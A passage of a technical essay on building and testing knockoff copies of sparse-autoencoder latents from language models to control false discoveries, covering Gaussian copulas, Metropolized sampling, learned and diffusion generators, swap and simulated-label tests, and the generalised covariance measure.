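The same model can produce valid copies if the generator starts from the real rows. It would draw a hidden Gaussian vector that could have produced the real row, make a Gaussian knockoff of that vector, and convert each entry back into a latent value. Swapping two hidden entries swaps the corresponding visible ones, so the copies are exact if the copula model is correct. Drawing the hidden vector is the difficult step because the hidden value behind a zero could be anything below 1.645, and its distribution depends on the hidden values of all the other latents. Each row therefore needs its own simulation.

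Rank transforms make any continuous column Gaussian by replacing each value with its rank in the column and converting the ranks to Gaussian values. But if 95% of a column is zero, those rows all tie. Giving them the same rank leaves a spike in the distribution. Breaking the ties at random makes the column Gaussian, but most of its values are then noise, and its correlation with whether the latent is active is only 0.47. The noise also doesn't depend on the other latents, which carry information about the values hidden by the zeros, so the columns still aren't jointly Gaussian.

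Microbiome researchers use a similar workaround, which *Aggregating Knockoffs for False Discovery Rate Control* (2019) calls standard. They replace each zero with half the smallest observed abundance before taking logarithms. This avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but the replaced values are all still tied. Ranking the values in each column doesn't remove a scale shared across columns either, because the most extreme ranks still fall in the same rows.

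Even a correctly sampled Gaussian copula can misstate how often groups of latents fire together. Suppose a topic occurs in 10% of rows, and ten latents each fire independently on half of the rows with that topic. Each latent then fires on 5% of all rows, and each pair fires together on 2.5%. A Gaussian copula can match both rates with a correlation of about 0.8 between the hidden values, but all ten latents would then fire together on about 0.6% of rows, compared with 0.01% in the original data. The hidden-topic model would reproduce the 0.01% rate.

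A more flexible surrogate doesn't always control false discoveries better than a Gaussian. *Nonparametric Bayesian Knockoff Generators for Feature Selection Under Complex Data Structure* (2021) compared Gaussian copies with copies from a Bayesian model on simulated microbiome counts, with 200 observations of 240 taxa. Across eight scenarios, the Gaussian copies controlled the FDR best, while the Bayesian copies found more of the relevant taxa. However, the counts averaged about 42 per taxon, so zeros were probably rare.

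### Knowing only the family

All these models have parameters that must be estimated, which introduces error. Huang and Janson avoid this error by conditioning on a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about the parameters. Given this summary, the distribution of the data doesn't depend on the unknown parameters, so it is possible to construct exact copies without knowing them.

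Independent on/off latents with unknown activation rates are a simple example. The sufficient statistic is the number of active rows for each latent. Given that number, every arrangement of the active rows is equally likely, so a random shuffle of the column is an exact knockoff. Matching an unknown rate closely enough for the bound of Barber and colleagues could take millions of inputs, but here the rate doesn't matter at all. (Shuffling works only because this model makes the latents independent. For correlated latents it fails, as before.)

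The guarantee holds at any sample size, and the family of distributions can have on the order of as many parameters as the number of rows, including unlabelled ones, times the number of features. With 4,096 rows and 512 latents as features, that product is about 2 million, while a Gaussian family needs only about 132,000 parameters.

Conditioning on a sufficient statistic works only if the true distribution belongs to the assumed family. It removes errors in the parameters of a Gaussian, but not the error of using a Gaussian for latents with exact zeros. Making the family as large as possible doesn't help. A family that allows any joint distribution of 512 on/off latents has $2^{512} - 1$ parameters, and its sufficient statistic is the unordered list of rows. If no two rows have the same pattern in the other 511 latents, that list determines the remaining latent's value in every row, so the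 only possible copy is the original.

### Sampling from any known density

If a researcher had a good formula for the joint density of the latents, they could use it to generate exact knockoffs. *Metropolized Knockoff Sampling* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this with any such formula, even one known only up to a constant factor.

The generator has to draw the copies one at a time, because they must also have the right relationship with each other. Suppose two Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.9, and the generator draws a copy of each from that feature's distribution given the other original feature. Each copy then has the right correlation with the other original, but the two copies have a correlation of only about 0.73 with each other. To avoid this, the generator has to draw the second copy given the first copy as well as the originals.

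For each feature, the method of Bates and colleagues proposes a new value and accepts it with a probability calculated from the density, as in the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. An accepted value becomes the copy. If the method rejects the proposal, the copy equals the original in that row, which reduces power but doesn't affect validity.

If a latent's original value is zero and every proposal comes from a continuous distribution, the algorithm rejects every move, because the reverse move would have to land on exactly zero. Bates and colleagues suggest rounding proposals to the nearest possible value when features are discrete. For a latent with a learned threshold, the generator could similarly set any proposal below the threshold to zero.

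The main obstacle is computation. Each time the algorithm evaluates the density after drawing several copies, it has to account for every earlier decision to accept or reject, so the number of evaluations can double with each feature. Bates and colleagues proved that, for completely general densities, any valid procedure that can only evaluate the density needs at least $2^m - 1$ evaluations for a row in which the copies differ from the originals in $m$ features.

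The method can take less computation if each feature interacts directly with only a few others. The number of evaluations is then on the order of $p\,2^w$, where $w$ is the treewidth, a measure of how far the network of interactions is from a tree. For a chain of 500 heavy-tailed features, each depending only on the one before, each row took about 1.6 seconds, so 4,096 rows would take under two hours on one processor core. For an Ising model on a 10 by 10 grid, in which on/off variables tend to agree with their neighbours, each row took about 12 seconds.

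An Ising model resembles a model of which latents fire together, except that latents' interactions aren't limited to a few neighbours on a grid. If a topic links 30 latents directly to one another, changing all of them takes at least a billion evaluations per row. For large grids, Bates and colleagues partly solved this problem by keeping the copies of some features equal to their originals, so that the rest split into small groups. The fixed features can vary between rows, so most copies still differ from their originals in most rows. Hidden-variable models avoid the problem by treating the latents as independent once the topic is known.

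### Learned generators

A neural network can learn to make knockoff copies without a formula for the density. Romano and colleagues trained a network that takes a row of features and random noise and outputs a copy. There are no correct copies to learn from, so the training loss measures how far the output is from swap symmetry. It compares the distribution of originals and copies before and after two swaps, one of all features and one of a random half. Other terms encourage matching covariances and low correlation between each feature and its copy. Romano and colleagues proved that the expected swap loss is zero only for exact knockoffs, which a trained network can only approximate.

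Bin Masud and colleagues compared four learned generators, training each on 2,000 rows of 100 features. They tested a version of Romano and colleagues' network; KnockoffGAN, which trains four networks together, partly against one another; DDLK, which is based on likelihoods; and their own generator, sRMMD. The sRMMD loss uses a smoothed version of multivariate ranks to reduce the influence of extreme values. All four generators controlled the FDR for Gaussian features and for a Gaussian mixture with equal means. These are the results for the other two distributions at a target FDR of 0.1.

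| Generator | Multivariate t, 3 degrees of freedom | Sparse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Romano and colleagues' network, without the covariance term | controlled | too high |
| KnockoffGAN | controlled | controlled |
| DDLK | too high | too high |
| sRMMD | controlled | controlled |

sRMMD's developers ran the comparison, so it may favour sRMMD. Romano and colleagues' original network passed the sparse Gaussian test after training on 10,000 rows, so whether a generator passes can depend on its training data and settings. On real data about metabolites and bowel disease, DDLK led to the selection of almost every metabolite.

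SAE latents would be harder to copy than any of these distributions. A network with an ordinary output layer almost never produces an exact zero, although a final ReLU would fix that. Rare latents are a bigger problem. Bin Masud and colleagues calculated the loss on batches of 500 rows, and a latent with an activation rate of 0.1% is zero on all 500 rows in about 60% of batches. Most training steps would therefore contain no information about its active values. The zeros are also a problem for sRMMD because its theory of ranks assumes continuous distributions, which have no ties.

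### A diffusion model of activations

A more ambitious approach is to learn the distribution of the network's activations. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion residual-stream vectors from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data and can then generate new samples from pure noise. The vectors came from the middle layers of two Llama models with roughly 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each training run used one graphics processor, and the longest took 5.6 days.

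They checked the samples by calculating the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated vectors and 50,000 real ones. They compared it with the distance between two sets of real vectors, which is due to sampling error alone.

| Source of the vectors | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Real vectors | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Largest diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions of real vectors | 1.99 | 6.91 |

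The diffusion samples are closer to real activations than SAE reconstructions are, but the Fréchet distance doesn't show that they improve on a Gaussian, because it uses only the means and covariances of the two sets. Samples from a Gaussian fitted to the real activations would score close to the first row of the table, whatever the true shape of the distribution.

In another, more informative test, they mixed real activations from the 8-billion-parameter model with noise, used the diffusion model to remove the noise, and put the results back into the language model. This raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions. The diffusion model had evidently learned structure that the language model's predictions depend on, though a comparison with a Gaussian denoiser would have been useful.

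Such a model could also generate SAE latents if its samples were passed through the SAE's encoder. The encoder would produce exact zeros, and a TopK encoder would also limit the number of active latents. If the sampled activations were accurate, the latents would fire together as they do on real activations.

### From samples to knockoffs

Even a perfect sampler of activations does not produce valid knockoffs, because its samples are drawn independently of the real rows. Using them as knockoffs would repeat the mistake in the gut-bacteria study.

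Adding noise to a real activation vector and then drawing a clean vector at random from those that could have produced the noisy one does not generally produce valid knockoffs. Exchanging the two complete clean vectors leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but knockoffs also require this when only one feature is swapped. For example, if two Gaussian features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and we add independent noise with variance 1 to each, the copy of the second feature has a correlation of about 0.62 with the first feature instead of the required 0.9. If the first feature is a real signal and the second is null, the null feature then scores higher than its copy too often.

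A valid generator needs the distribution of one latent given all the others and the copies made so far. A diffusion model trained on complete vectors doesn't provide that distribution directly. Computing it from the model's density would require the exponential amount of computation that Bates and colleagues identified, because nothing guarantees that activations have a simple network of interactions.

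Estimating these conditional distributions directly may be easier. A researcher could fit one model that predicts whether the first latent is active from the other 511, and another that predicts its value when active. These models would generate the first copy for every row, including the unlabelled ones. The researcher would then add that copy as an input column and repeat the process for each remaining latent. The models for the last latent would have 1,022 inputs, made up of 511 latents and 511 copies. This would take 512 rounds of fitting, and errors in early copies would carry over to later ones. The exponential lower bound doesn't apply because the copies would only be approximate.

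Barber and colleagues also discuss estimating each feature's distribution separately, by regressing it on the others. Their error bound still applies if the copies have the right symmetry for each estimate, even if no joint distribution agrees with all the estimates.

### How much unlabelled data is enough

Collecting more unlabelled activations takes only computing time, whereas a geneticist who wants more unlabelled data needs more people's genomes. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would therefore run a billion tokens through Pythia-70M in about 23 minutes, and through a model with 8 billion parameters in about 44 hours.

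The Gaussian case gives a rough idea of how much data is needed. There, the number of unlabelled rows $N$ had to be much larger than $n\,s\,(\log p)^2$, where $s$ is roughly the number of latents that each latent depends on directly. For $n = 4{,}096$ labelled rows and $p = 512$ latents, this threshold is about $160{,}000\,s$ rows, or about $3.2\,s$ million tokens if each row is a sentence of 20 tokens.

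| Direct links per latent, $s$ | Sentences that $N$ must far exceed | Equivalent in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 million | 32 million |
| 50 | 8 million | 160 million |
| 512 | 82 million | 1.6 billion |

Luo and colleagues used a billion tokens, which would make 50 million such sentences. That is about 31 times the requirement for 10 links and 6 times the requirement for 50, but less than the requirement for 512. Unknown constants aside, a billion tokens could well be enough if each latent depends directly on only a few others. Doubling the number of labelled rows doubles the requirement.

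The number of latents matters much less. Using all 32,768 latents of Enkhbayar's SAE instead of 512 would multiply the figure by only 2.8 for the same $s$. With this much unlabelled text, the main reason to discard 98% of the latents would be computational, since the full precision matrix has about a billion entries.

These figures are for a Gaussian. For a two-part model, the number of active rows is a better guide. In a billion tokens, a latent with an activation rate of 0.1% is active about a million times, which is plenty for estimating the distribution of its active values. Two unrelated latents with that rate would be active together about 1,000 times, and three about once. The data could therefore reveal most links between pairs of rare latents, but links that appear only in groups of three or more would have to come from the model's assumptions, such as a shared topic.

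### Dependent tokens and mismatched text

Tokens from the same text are not independent, so a billion tokens provide less information than a billion independent observations. If a latent's values at two positions in the same 1,000-token text have an average correlation of 0.1, a billion tokens estimate its mean about as well as 10 million independent ones. If the latent marks a topic and keeps the same value throughout each text, they are equivalent to only a million. Luo and colleagues trained on nearly every token but used only one per document to compute the Fréchet distance. Dependence in the unlabelled text only makes the surrogate less accurate, but dependence between labelled rows violates an assumption of the FDR theorem.

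The unlabelled text also has to resemble the text in the study. Suppose a latent fires on 5% of film-review sentences but only 1% of web sentences. A surrogate fitted to web text would produce copies that fire too rarely for film reviews. If the copies are independent of their originals, then when only one of the two is active, the odds are about 5 to 1 that it is the original. Collecting more web text would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the web rate. A researcher could train most of the surrogate on web text and then refit the activation rates on unlabelled film reviews. If latents fire together in different combinations in reviews, those relationships would need refitting too.

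Text length, pooling and token positions have to match as well. Luo and colleagues excluded the special marker at the start of each document, where Llama models have their massive activations, so their diffusion models don't describe data that include it.

The surrogate also has to be fitted to activations from the same network. When Luo and colleagues applied the diffusion model for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to that model's instruction-tuned version, denoising raised prediction loss by 0.086, compared with 0.051 on the original. The surrogate still worked fairly well, but the tolerances for knockoffs can be very tight, so it may need to be refitted even after fine-tuning.

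## How to test a surrogate before trusting it

Nobody has shown that any of these surrogates fits SAE latents, so researchers have to check the one they use. They can check whether the copies satisfy swap symmetry, which involves only the activations. They can also check whether the full analysis keeps its false discovery rate at the target, which depends on the labels, regression and threshold as well.

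A surrogate can fail the swap check and still give an acceptable error rate. Romano and colleagues note that rough copies may happen to control false discoveries, and Gaussian copies of binary features did so in several simulations. But even perfect copies don't protect an analysis that treats originals and copies differently. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the example of comparing a model's performance on the original data with its performance after a copy replaces one feature. That comparison lacks the symmetry the knockoff filter needs.

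### Comparing rows before and after a swap

Romano and colleagues test the two swaps from their training loss, of all the features and of a random half. They take one set of rows containing originals and copies, take a second, independent set, swap the chosen columns in the second, and measure how different the two sets are. They use four measures:

- **Covariance:** the squared difference between the covariance matrices of the two sets, summed over all entries.
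- **Maximum mean discrepancy:** the average similarity of rows within the first set plus the average within the second, minus twice the average similarity of rows from different sets. The similarity of two rows at distance $d$ is $\exp(-d^2/2\xi^2)$, where $\xi$ sets how quickly it falls.
- **Nearest neighbour:** the share of rows whose closest other row belongs to the same set. It is about one half if the sets have the same distribution.
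- **Energy distance:** twice the average distance between rows from different sets, minus the average distance within each set.

The test should use rows that weren't used to fit the generator, because a generator fitted to a small sample can produce copies that look nearly perfect on that sample and worse elsewhere. Romano and colleagues tested on batches of 1,000 new simulated rows, but they couldn't run these tests on their HIV data because they had no spare rows. A researcher with access to a language model can usually generate more activations for testing.

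This example uses the latent from earlier that equals 2 on 5% of rows and 0 on the rest, rescaled to variance 1 and paired with an independent Gaussian copy. The table shows the result each measure would give with plenty of data. Its covariance and nearest-neighbour rows compare (original, copy) pairs with swapped pairs, and the other rows compare the latent's own values with the copy's.

| Measure | Value for a valid copy | Value for the Gaussian copy |
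|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, $\xi = 1$ | 0 | 0.16 |
| Nearest neighbour, 1,000 rows per set | 0.5 | above 0.99 |
| Energy distance | 0 | 0.43 |
| Difference in the share of exact zeros | 0 | 0.95 |

The covariance measure detects no difference because the Gaussian formula matches covariances by design. It can still detect a badly estimated covariance matrix. The other measures all detect the copy easily, and counting zeros does so without having to choose a distance or similarity measure.

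The distance-based measures can lose almost all their power to detect a mismatch when they use all the latents at once. Suppose there are 512 independent latents like this one, each with an independent Gaussian copy. The squared distance between two rows then has exactly the same mean and variance whether the rows come from the same set or from different sets. With 1,000 rows per set, the mismatch raises the energy statistic that Romano and colleagues use by about 0.06, but the statistic's standard deviation is about 1. A surrogate that gets every column badly wrong would therefore pass. Also running the tests on single latents and small groups avoids this problem.

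Simple counts can also target the properties that matter for latents. If the copies are valid, the copy of latent $j$ must fire together with latent $k$ as often as latent $j$ itself does:

$$\Pr(\tilde X_j > 0,\ X_k > 0) = \Pr(X_j > 0,\ X_k > 0).$$

This check detects shuffled columns, which have the right share of zeros but no longer depend on other latents. A similar check for a shared scale compares the average of $\tilde X_j^2 X_k^2$ with the average of $X_j^2 X_k^2$, after centring and rescaling the columns. In the earlier example where half the rows are three times as large as the others, the original average is 1.64 and the Gaussian copy's is 1.

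### A classifier as the test

In *When knockoffs fail*, Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024) test the copies with a classifier instead of a fixed measure of distance. They label the real rows 0 and the copied rows 1, train the classifier on part of this data and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the copies have the same distribution as the originals, the accuracy should be near 50%.

The choice of classifier matters for SAE latents. Logistic regression on the raw values could not distinguish real latents from a Gaussian copy with the same mean, because its best coefficients would all be zero. A decision tree could isolate the exact zeros in the real latents with two splits and classify almost every sample correctly.

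The classifier receives real rows and copied rows separately, so it can't detect whether each copy is paired with its original. Blain and colleagues demonstrated this by taking valid Gaussian knockoffs and shuffling half of the pairings. The classifier test can't detect this change, but the FDR rose above its 5% target. They ran only ten repetitions, which is enough to reveal a large failure.

Blain and colleagues therefore add a second check, which matches real rows to copied rows to minimise the total distance. If the best matching differs from the original pairing, they conclude that the copies can't be valid. This conclusion is too strong, because when features are independent, a fresh independent draw is a valid copy, and the best matching would almost never recover the original pairs. A mismatch is a reason to look more closely, and is mostly a concern when features are strongly correlated.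 Blain and colleagues acknowledge that passing both checks doesn't prove swap symmetry.

One test of the classifier used simulated Gaussian data with 500 rows and 500 features, arranged in a 10 by 10 by 5 grid. Smoothing across the grid made neighbouring features correlated. A tenth of the features affected a numerical label, and the Gaussian copies used a covariance matrix estimated with the graphical lasso. The FDR stayed under control up to a smoothing width of 0.5, which gives local correlations similar to those in brain scans. At larger widths, the FDR rose substantially above the target, and the classifier's accuracy rose clearly above chance. Because the features were Gaussian, the failure came from estimating the covariances.

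Accuracy also depends on the amount of data. When Blain and colleagues increased the number of rows from 100 to 2,000, accuracy rose for most methods, probably because the classifier had more examples to learn from. So an accuracy of 55% on a small sample could indicate a worse surrogate than 60% on a large one.

Their most realistic experiment used brain-scan data from seven tasks, each with 1,556 samples and 1,000 features. They fitted a lasso to one task, treated its coefficients as the truth, and used them to generate labels from the real features of another task, which gave 42 ordered pairs of tasks. With Gaussian copies, all five knockoff-based methods they tried had too many false discoveries, and the classifier told copies from originals with 95% accuracy. With their repaired copies, the classifier's accuracy fell to 51% and the methods controlled false discoveries.

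### The repair, and why it may not suit latents

Blain and colleagues make the repaired copies by using a lasso regression to predict each feature from all the other features and the copies made so far. Each row of the copy is the prediction for that row plus the prediction error from a randomly chosen row. A faster version leaves out the earlier copies, so all the regressions can run in parallel. Its results were very similar in their experiments, although the copies it makes can have the wrong relationship with one another.

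This method avoids estimating a large covariance matrix, but its proof still assumes Gaussian features. Under that assumption, the prediction error has the same distribution in every row, so errors from different rows are interchangeable. This fails for a sparse latent because its errors are large mainly in rows where it fires, and whether it fires depends on the other latents. Shuffling the errors across rows also loses any scale that the latents in a row share.

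Exact zeros mostly disappear as well. If a latent is zero in the row that supplies the error, the copy equals the difference between the predictions for the two rows, which is zero only if the predictions are identical, for example because all the latents used in the regression are inactive in both rows. The brain-scan result is good evidence that poor covariance estimates can cause false discoveries and that regressions can help, but it gives little reason to expect the same fix to work for SAE latents.

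### The simulated-label test

A researcher can measure the error rate directly by keeping the real activations and inventing the labels. Romano and colleagues, who credit Candès and colleagues with the idea, used it on the HIV mutations. It could work as follows for a study of SAE latents.

1. Fix every step of the analysis, including how it pools tokens, filters latents, makes copies, fits the regression and sets the threshold.
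2. Collect activations from a large pool of text of the same kind as in the study.
3. Choose some latents and a rule that turns their values, plus independent noise, into a label.
4. Draw as many rows as the real study has and generate their labels.
5. Run the complete analysis from the beginning, with new random numbers for the copies.
6. Count the reported latents that the rule doesn't use and divide by the length of the list, or record zero if the list is empty.
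7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with new rows and average the results.

The filter should run inside the loop because it can keep different latents in different samples. Discarding latents also changes which of the others are null, as explained earlier. The simplest solution is to choose the rule's latents from those the filter keeps in every sample. Every other latent in the analysis is then exactly null, because the label depends only on the chosen latents and the noise.

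The simulated labels should also be about as hard to predict as the real ones. Enkhbayar's regression classified 77.4% of its training sentences correctly, and 332 of its 512 knockoff statistics were positive. A simulation that gives similar figures and selects about 129 latents is more relevant than one with much stronger signals. The brain-scan experiment suggests getting realistic rules for the labels by fitting a regression to a different set of labelled reviews and using its coefficients.

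It also helps to check that the test can detect an invalid surrogate. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) made deliberately invalid copies by shuffling each feature across samples. If shuffled copies pass a simulated-label test, the test's rule is probably too easy to pass, for instance because the chosen latents have no correlated neighbours.

### How many repetitions

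The number of repetitions depends on how much the false discovery proportion varies from one run to the next. Suppose the target is 0.10 and the researcher wants a 90% chance of detecting a true FDR of 0.15, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the FDR is exactly 0.10. If the proportion has standard deviation $\sigma$, the required number is about

$$\left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\,\sigma}{0.15 - 0.10}\right)^2.$$

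| Assumed standard deviation | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 35 |
| 0.20 | 138 |
| 0.35 | 420 |

A list as long as Enkhbayar's would probably vary by about 0.04 or 0.05 if the null signs are close to independent. Short lists vary more. The last row is close to the worst case, in which either none or all of each run's discoveries are false. A standard deviation of 0.20 is a cautious starting point, and a few pilot runs would give a better estimate.

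Testing several rules requires more repetitions per rule. If each of ten rules has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the runs for different rules are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Reducing the chance to 0.5% per rule raises the number of repetitions needed for each rule from 138 to about 240.

This is practical for a small model. At 20 tokens per sentence, 138 samples of 4,096 sentences contain about 11 million tokens. The processor assumed earlier would run them through Pythia-70M in about 16 seconds, so the regressions would take most of the time. If there isn't enough suitable text, the samples can overlap, but the average then describes that pool of text more than the wider population.

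The signs of the null statistics provide a second measurement from the same runs. The researcher can fix a threshold in advance, such as Enkhbayar's 0.158, and count the null statistics above it and those below its negative. About 210 independent signs are enough to distinguish a 60% chance of a positive sign from 50%, with the same error probabilities as before. The filter's own threshold is unsuitable for this count because the filter stops where negative values happen to be scarce.

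### Which label rules to try

Generating labels from a linear rule with Gaussian noise is a natural starting point, but the test can be too lenient. For such labels, the original knockoff method of Barber and Candès controls the FDR for any feature distribution, using copies that match the sample's covariances exactly. A surrogate could therefore pass because the labels are simple, even if it is a poor one. The rule should at least produce the same type of label as the study, so a sentiment study needs yes-or-no labels.

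Nonlinear rules test whether a null latent and its copy have the same average relationship with the label. The opposed pair from earlier is a useful case because its null member beat its Gaussian copy almost every time. Researchers could look for such pairs in their own SAE and include one member in the rule.

Rare latents need separate rules, and some of these rules should have only about ten relevant latents, because the signs of rare null latents are less balanced at the high thresholds that go with short lists. The test should include rare null latents even when the chosen latents are common, because only null latents can become false discoveries.

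A shared scale can favour null originals over their Gaussian copies, so at least one labelling rule should use latents that tend to be large in the same rows, such as rows from long texts or tokens with large activation vectors. The label could be a weighted sum of these latents or, in a yes-or-no study, indicate whether that sum exceeds a threshold. The scale should affect the label only through the chosen latents. If the rule used text length directly, any latent that helped to predict length could be a correct discovery.

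### What a pass leaves open

Passing the test covers only the labelling rules that the researcher tried, and real labels may follow a different rule. For example, people don't use SAE latents to judge a film review, so many latents may each add a little information that no short rule includes. Trying varied rules makes an undetected failure less likely, but it can't replace a theorem that covers every possible label.

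Correlated latents make the count of false discoveries harder to interpret. Splitting can spread a concept across latents with dependent scores, as Guo and colleagues describe. If the rule uses only one of those latents, the test counts selecting any of the others as a false discovery, although a researcher looking for the concept might accept any of them. Counting groups of related latents would better match that researcher's goal, but the knockoff guarantee applies to individual latents, so only counting them individually tests it.

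Shuffling the real labels is easier than inventing a rule, but it only tests the case with no signal, where every discovery is false. It would catch gross failures, such as the statistic that counts exact zeros, but it misses failures that arise when null latents correlate with real signals, because shuffling removes those signals. Shuffled columns, which are poor copies of correlated latents, could easily pass this test. Huang and Janson make the related point that permutation tests ordinarily test whether a feature and a label are related at all, without accounting for the other features.

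### Tests on language models

No published study appears to have tested knockoffs on language-model activations with simulated labels. Enkhbayar's study reports neither this test nor a swap test. The closest examples use real HIV mutations and brain scans, whose distributions differ from those of SAE latents in ways that could change the result.

*SynthSAEBench* also uses simulation, but to measure how well a trained SAE recovers known features. It generates artificial activations from 16,384 such features and, for example, treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses those artificial activations to check whether common benchmark scores track true SAE quality, which researchers can't calculate for real models. A simulated-label test can use real activations because researchers need to know only which latents determine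 the label, not which features the language model truly has.

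## Guarantees that need no model of the activations

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if a test's false-positive rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which a feature is null, then it detects any given non-null feature at most 5% of the time, no matter how strong the signal is or how many rows there are. A test that is valid for every possible distribution of activations therefore can't usefully replace surrogate distributions, any of which might be wrong, or simulated-label tests, which cover only the label rules that a researcher tries.

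The proof hides one variable inside another. Suppose the "superb" latent has the value 2.31 in some row, and another latent, which adds information about the label, is either on or off. If the other latent is on, we change 2.31 to 2.3100000001. The "superb" latent now reveals whether the other latent is on, so the other latent adds no further information and has become null. But the data have changed by only a ten-billionth, so a test that reported the other latent before will almost certainly still report it, and the discovery will now be false. A test could look for information in the tenth decimal place, but the proof uses so many possible hiding places that no test can check them all.

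The theorem requires only the features that the test conditions on to be continuous, so it still applies when the label is yes-or-no. SAE latents have exact zeros, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, but the same trick works in any row where some other latent is active.

The theorem doesn't apply to knockoffs because they assume the feature distribution is known. Some assumption is unavoidable, but it doesn't have to cover the whole joint distribution.

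### Two regressions instead of a distribution

Shah and Peters propose a test that needs only two averages, the average value of the latent given all the others and the average label given those same latents. The researcher estimates both with any regression method, $\hat f$ for the latent and $\hat g$ for the label, and multiplies the prediction errors in each row:

$$R_i = \{X_{ij} - \hat f(X_{i,-j})\}\,\{Y_i - \hat g(X_{i,-j})\}, \qquad T_j = \frac{\sum_i R_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}}.$$

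If the latent is null and the regressions are accurate enough, $T_j$ is approximately standard normal. They call this the generalised covariance measure (GCM).

The test is "doubly robust", meaning that accuracy in one regression can make up for errors in the other. Errors in the two regressions shift $T_j$ only through their product, so the product of the two mean squared errors has to be much smaller than $1/n$, but neither has to be that small alone. If the unpredictable parts of the latent and the label both have variance 1, the shift is at most about $\sqrt n$ times the product of the root-mean-square errors.

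With 4,096 rows and 512 latents, least squares gives an error of about 0.35 for each regression, even if both averages are linear. The limit on the shift is then 8 standard errors, which is too large to be useful, although the actual shift may be far smaller. Fitting the latent's regression on 10 million unlabelled sentences would reduce its error to about 0.007 and the limit to 0.16 standard errors. A shift of that size would raise a one-sided error rate from 5% to 6.9%, or from 0.1% to 0.17%. For Pythia-70M, computing those activations would take about five minutes on the processor assumed earlier.

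This test can handle two of the cases where Gaussian knockoffs failed. In the opposed pair, $\max(g,0)$ and $\max(-g,0)$, the second latent averages 0.80 when the first is zero and is always zero otherwise. A decision tree with one split can learn this relationship, and the test then works even if the regression for the label is poor.

A shared scale is also harmless to the GCM if the sample is large enough. Shah and Peters give the example of $X = ZN_X$ and $Y = ZN_Y$, where $Z$, $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are independent standard Gaussians. $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, so the null is true, but the variance of $XY$ is 3, while the product of the separate variances is 1. An ordinary partial-correlation test uses the separate variances, so at a nominal level of 5% it would reject about 26% of the time. The GCM avoids this error by estimating the variance from the products themselves.

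The test's main weakness is that it can miss real signals. It measures average covariance, so it can't detect a latent that makes a positive label more likely in some contexts and less likely by the same amount in others, as in the example of two coin flips.

Niu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Saddlepoint approximations for plug-in resampling* that normal approximations are worst when both the feature and the outcome are sparse. A sparse latent alone can also make them inaccurate. If a latent is active on four of 4,096 rows and the label is balanced, all four rows will have the same label by chance one time in eight. $T_j$ is then about 2 in absolute value, and under the normal approximation a value at least that large has a probability of 4.5%. Niu, Huang and colleagues replace the normal approximation with a more accurate formula for the tails, but it requires a fitted distribution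 of the feature given the others.

### The link to model-X tests

Niu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence testing*, connected the GCM to the methods that need a distribution for the features. They studied the distilled conditional randomization test, which draws many copies of a feature from its distribution given the others. This test uses the same sum of products of prediction errors as the GCM and checks whether the real feature's sum is unusually large compared with the copies' sums.

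If the distribution is known exactly, the test is valid however badly the researcher predicts the label. Estimating the distribution from the same data removes this protection. In one counterexample, the fitted coefficients for the feature are too small by a fraction $c/\sqrt n$, and the researcher doesn't model the label at all. With $c = 2$ and 4,096 rows, the coefficients are only 3% too small, but the false-positive rate is about 41% instead of 5% if the other features explain half the variance of both the feature and the label. In a simulation with 1,600 rows and 400 other features, predicting the label with a lasso lowered the false-positive rate nearly to its target.

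They also proved that, under suitable conditions, the randomization test and the GCM give the same answer in large samples, where only the conditional mean and variance of the copies matter. For this statistic, Gaussian copies of a sparse latent would therefore work as well as copies with exact zeros with enough data, provided that the conditional mean is right. That mean can be nonlinear, whereas the Gaussian knockoff formula makes it linear.

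Chakraborty, Zhang and Katsevich (2024), in *Doubly robust and computationally efficient high-dimensional variable selection*, leave open whether this double robustness extends to knockoffs. Niu and colleagues also found that many earlier simulations of model-X methods had little confounding, meaning that the other features created only a weak correlation between a null feature and the label. Those simulations may therefore overstate how robust the methods are.

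Computation is another obstacle. The projected covariance measure, which extends the GCM to detect more complicated relationships, needs $3p + 1$ regressions for $p$ features, or 1,537 for 512 latents and 98,305 for all 32,768. Chakraborty and colleagues reduced this to two model fits plus some resampling, making it 10 to 100 times faster with almost the same power. However, one of the two fitted models is a joint distribution for the features, so their method needs the surrogate again, although only to calculate averages.

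### Modelling the label instead

Another option is to treat the activations as fixed and make assumptions about the label. The original knockoff method of Barber and Candès assumes the label follows a linear model with Gaussian noise. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Transformational Sparsity* (2021) introduced Split Knockoffs, which extends the idea to linear combinations of the model's coefficients, such as the difference between two of them.

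*Split Group Knockoffs*, presented at ICML 2026, extends it again to groups of such combinations. For example, a group could contain all the differences between two language models' coefficients within one school subject. The paper proves FDR control for groups and uses the method to audit language models' behaviour. In the audit, disagreement between models was concentrated in subjects that demand more complex reasoning and language understanding.

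Cao and colleagues describe the original Split Knockoffs as limited to linear models with fixed features. *Split Group Knockoffs* builds on that procedure, so its guarantee most likely also assumes a response that is linear in the features with Gaussian noise. That would avoid any assumption about activations, but it would fit sentiment labels poorly. A yes-or-no label has a variance of 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and 0.09 when one has a probability of 90%, so its noise is neither Gaussian nor constant in variance. Cao and colleagues' own version allows other kinds of label, but it again requires the distribution of the features.

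### Shuffling the labels

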